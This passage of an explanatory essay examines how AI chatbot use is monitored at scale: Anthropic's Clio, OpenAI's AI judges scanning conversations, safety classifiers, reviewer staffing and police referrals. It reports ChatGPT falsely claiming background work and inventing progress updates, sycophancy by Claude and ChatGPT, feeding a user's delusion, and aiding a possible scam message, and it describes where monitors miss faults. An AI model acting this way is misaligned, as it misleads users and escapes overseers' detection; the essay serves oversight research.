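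So the defence depends on whether other methods cover what graders can't. Two of them examine real use on a much larger scale.

### Automatic analysis of chats

Anthropic's Clio analyses large numbers of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and reports patterns, so analysts can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections, describes four main steps:

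1. A language model extracts a short description from each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. A model summarises each cluster, and the system drops clusters that contain too few chats or users.
4. Another model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, with 1 for a summary that contains names or other direct identifiers.

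Automatic analysis can reveal patterns that no grader would notice in 30 chats a day. For example, Anthropic used a classifier to find that Claude was more sycophantic in chats about spirituality. A grader who saw three flattering answers about spirituality in a week couldn't tell that they were part of a pattern.

However, privacy protection makes rare faults harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum cluster size. If Clio drops clusters smaller than that, a fault in one chat in 100,000 won't appear until Clio has analysed about five million chats, and then only if it puts all 50 cases in the same cluster. A lower minimum would reveal rarer faults but make it easier to recognise the people involved.

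*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, warns that personal details could remain in the results if several safeguards fail together. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from the results.

OpenAI has tried a method aimed more directly at the chatbot's mistakes. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI models ("AI judges") searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset or discouraged. They then checked whether a mistake by ChatGPT might explain the change, and grouped similar mistakes. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for it in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

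The judges reviewed millions of conversations without a list of faults to look for. Some of what they found would be difficult to spot in a single response:

- ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, gave delivery times and reported progress, none of which was true. The user waited for hours.
- A user asked for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's macro deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran it and lost their data.
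- ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of further help, eight times in a row. Once would have been fine.

A grader who saw only the request for the macro and ChatGPT's reply might have given the answer a high score, but the judges could also see what happened next. They also identified known differences between three versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, which suggests that the faults they found were real.

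But a search that starts with unhappy users tends to miss faults that make users happy. Someone ChatGPT has just flattered is unlikely to become discouraged, at least in the same conversation, so the method looks poorly suited to finding flattery, the fault that caused OpenAI so much trouble in 2025. It can also miss harm to other people. In one case, ChatGPT helped polish a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges noticed only because the messages expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

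The analysis used only chats from users who let OpenAI train on their data, so it had much the same gap as the graders' sample. Human experts also supplied the severity ratings that OpenAI used to test the judges. GPT-5 matched those ratings more closely than older models did and was better at finding real faults without raising false alarms, so the method will probably improve as models do. People outside OpenAI still can't use the method to find out which faults the company has fixed.

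### Safety monitoring and the route for dangerous chats

Project Lily's graders must escalate safety concerns, but the published reports don't cover who receives these concerns, how quickly those people respond, or how many graders have raised one. Tracing the user may also be difficult, because graders don't see usernames and OpenAI may already have unlinked the conversation from the user's account.

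OpenAI relies mainly on software and specialised staff, rather than graders, to handle dangerous chats. The software flags conversations in which someone may be planning to hurt another person, and the staff read them. If they find an imminent threat, OpenAI may contact the police, and it can suspend or ban the account, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI doesn't report users to the police for threatening to harm themselves. In rare cases, trained reviewers may have these users' parents notified, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

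Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, describes a case that this system caught. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

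The man's lawyer said he owned no guns, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), so it is hard to know whether OpenAI prevented a killing. But the man had kept contacting the woman from temporary numbers after she tried to block him, and she didn't know about the threats he had typed into ChatGPT.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At 250 million conversations a day, and assuming each referral came from one conversation, about one conversation in 115 million led to a referral. If the 500 graders in the earlier illustration read conversations at random, they would see one of these every 21 years on average.

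Investigators can also connect accounts that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel, with copied academic work on its website and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people. A grader who saw just one request for a post might have judged only whether the post was well written.

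Monitoring finds only what a company has decided to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI at first didn't see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

In one of the best-known delusional conversations, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with grave implications for the world (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, later analysed the conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that OpenAI already had classifiers that would probably have flagged the conversation, but that it is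 unclear whether the company was using them on ChatGPT at the time.

Classifiers can also fail when a company does use them. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes underestimates how serious a conversation is. It has also said that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, which is worrying because a delusion like Brooks's can build up over many messages.

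OpenAI could lower the threshold for flagging a conversation, but its staff would then have more to read. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a real threat, and the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. With 250 million conversations a day, it would flag 225 real threats and about 25,000 harmless conversations. If each took five minutes to read, OpenAI would need more than 260 people working eight-hour days. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

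Software can respond faster than people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become more cautious when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It also said it was working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations that fixate on violence (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). These measures could help when a human reviewer would arrive too late, but they could also cut off a crime novelist, or someone who is frightened by their own thoughts and wants help.

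Staff who monitor chats have much more power than graders because they can ban a user or call the police, but the company decides when they should. According to Huxiu, American law lets a company voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency but sets no detailed standard for doing so. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. One of them involved an alleged threat against the company's chief executive.

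OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals doesn't show whether the company catches nearly every serious threat or misses most of them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many chats the software flagged, how many of those chats reviewers read and how long they took. They would also need to know about attacks by users whose chats OpenAI never flagged, and the company may learn about those attacks only from the police.
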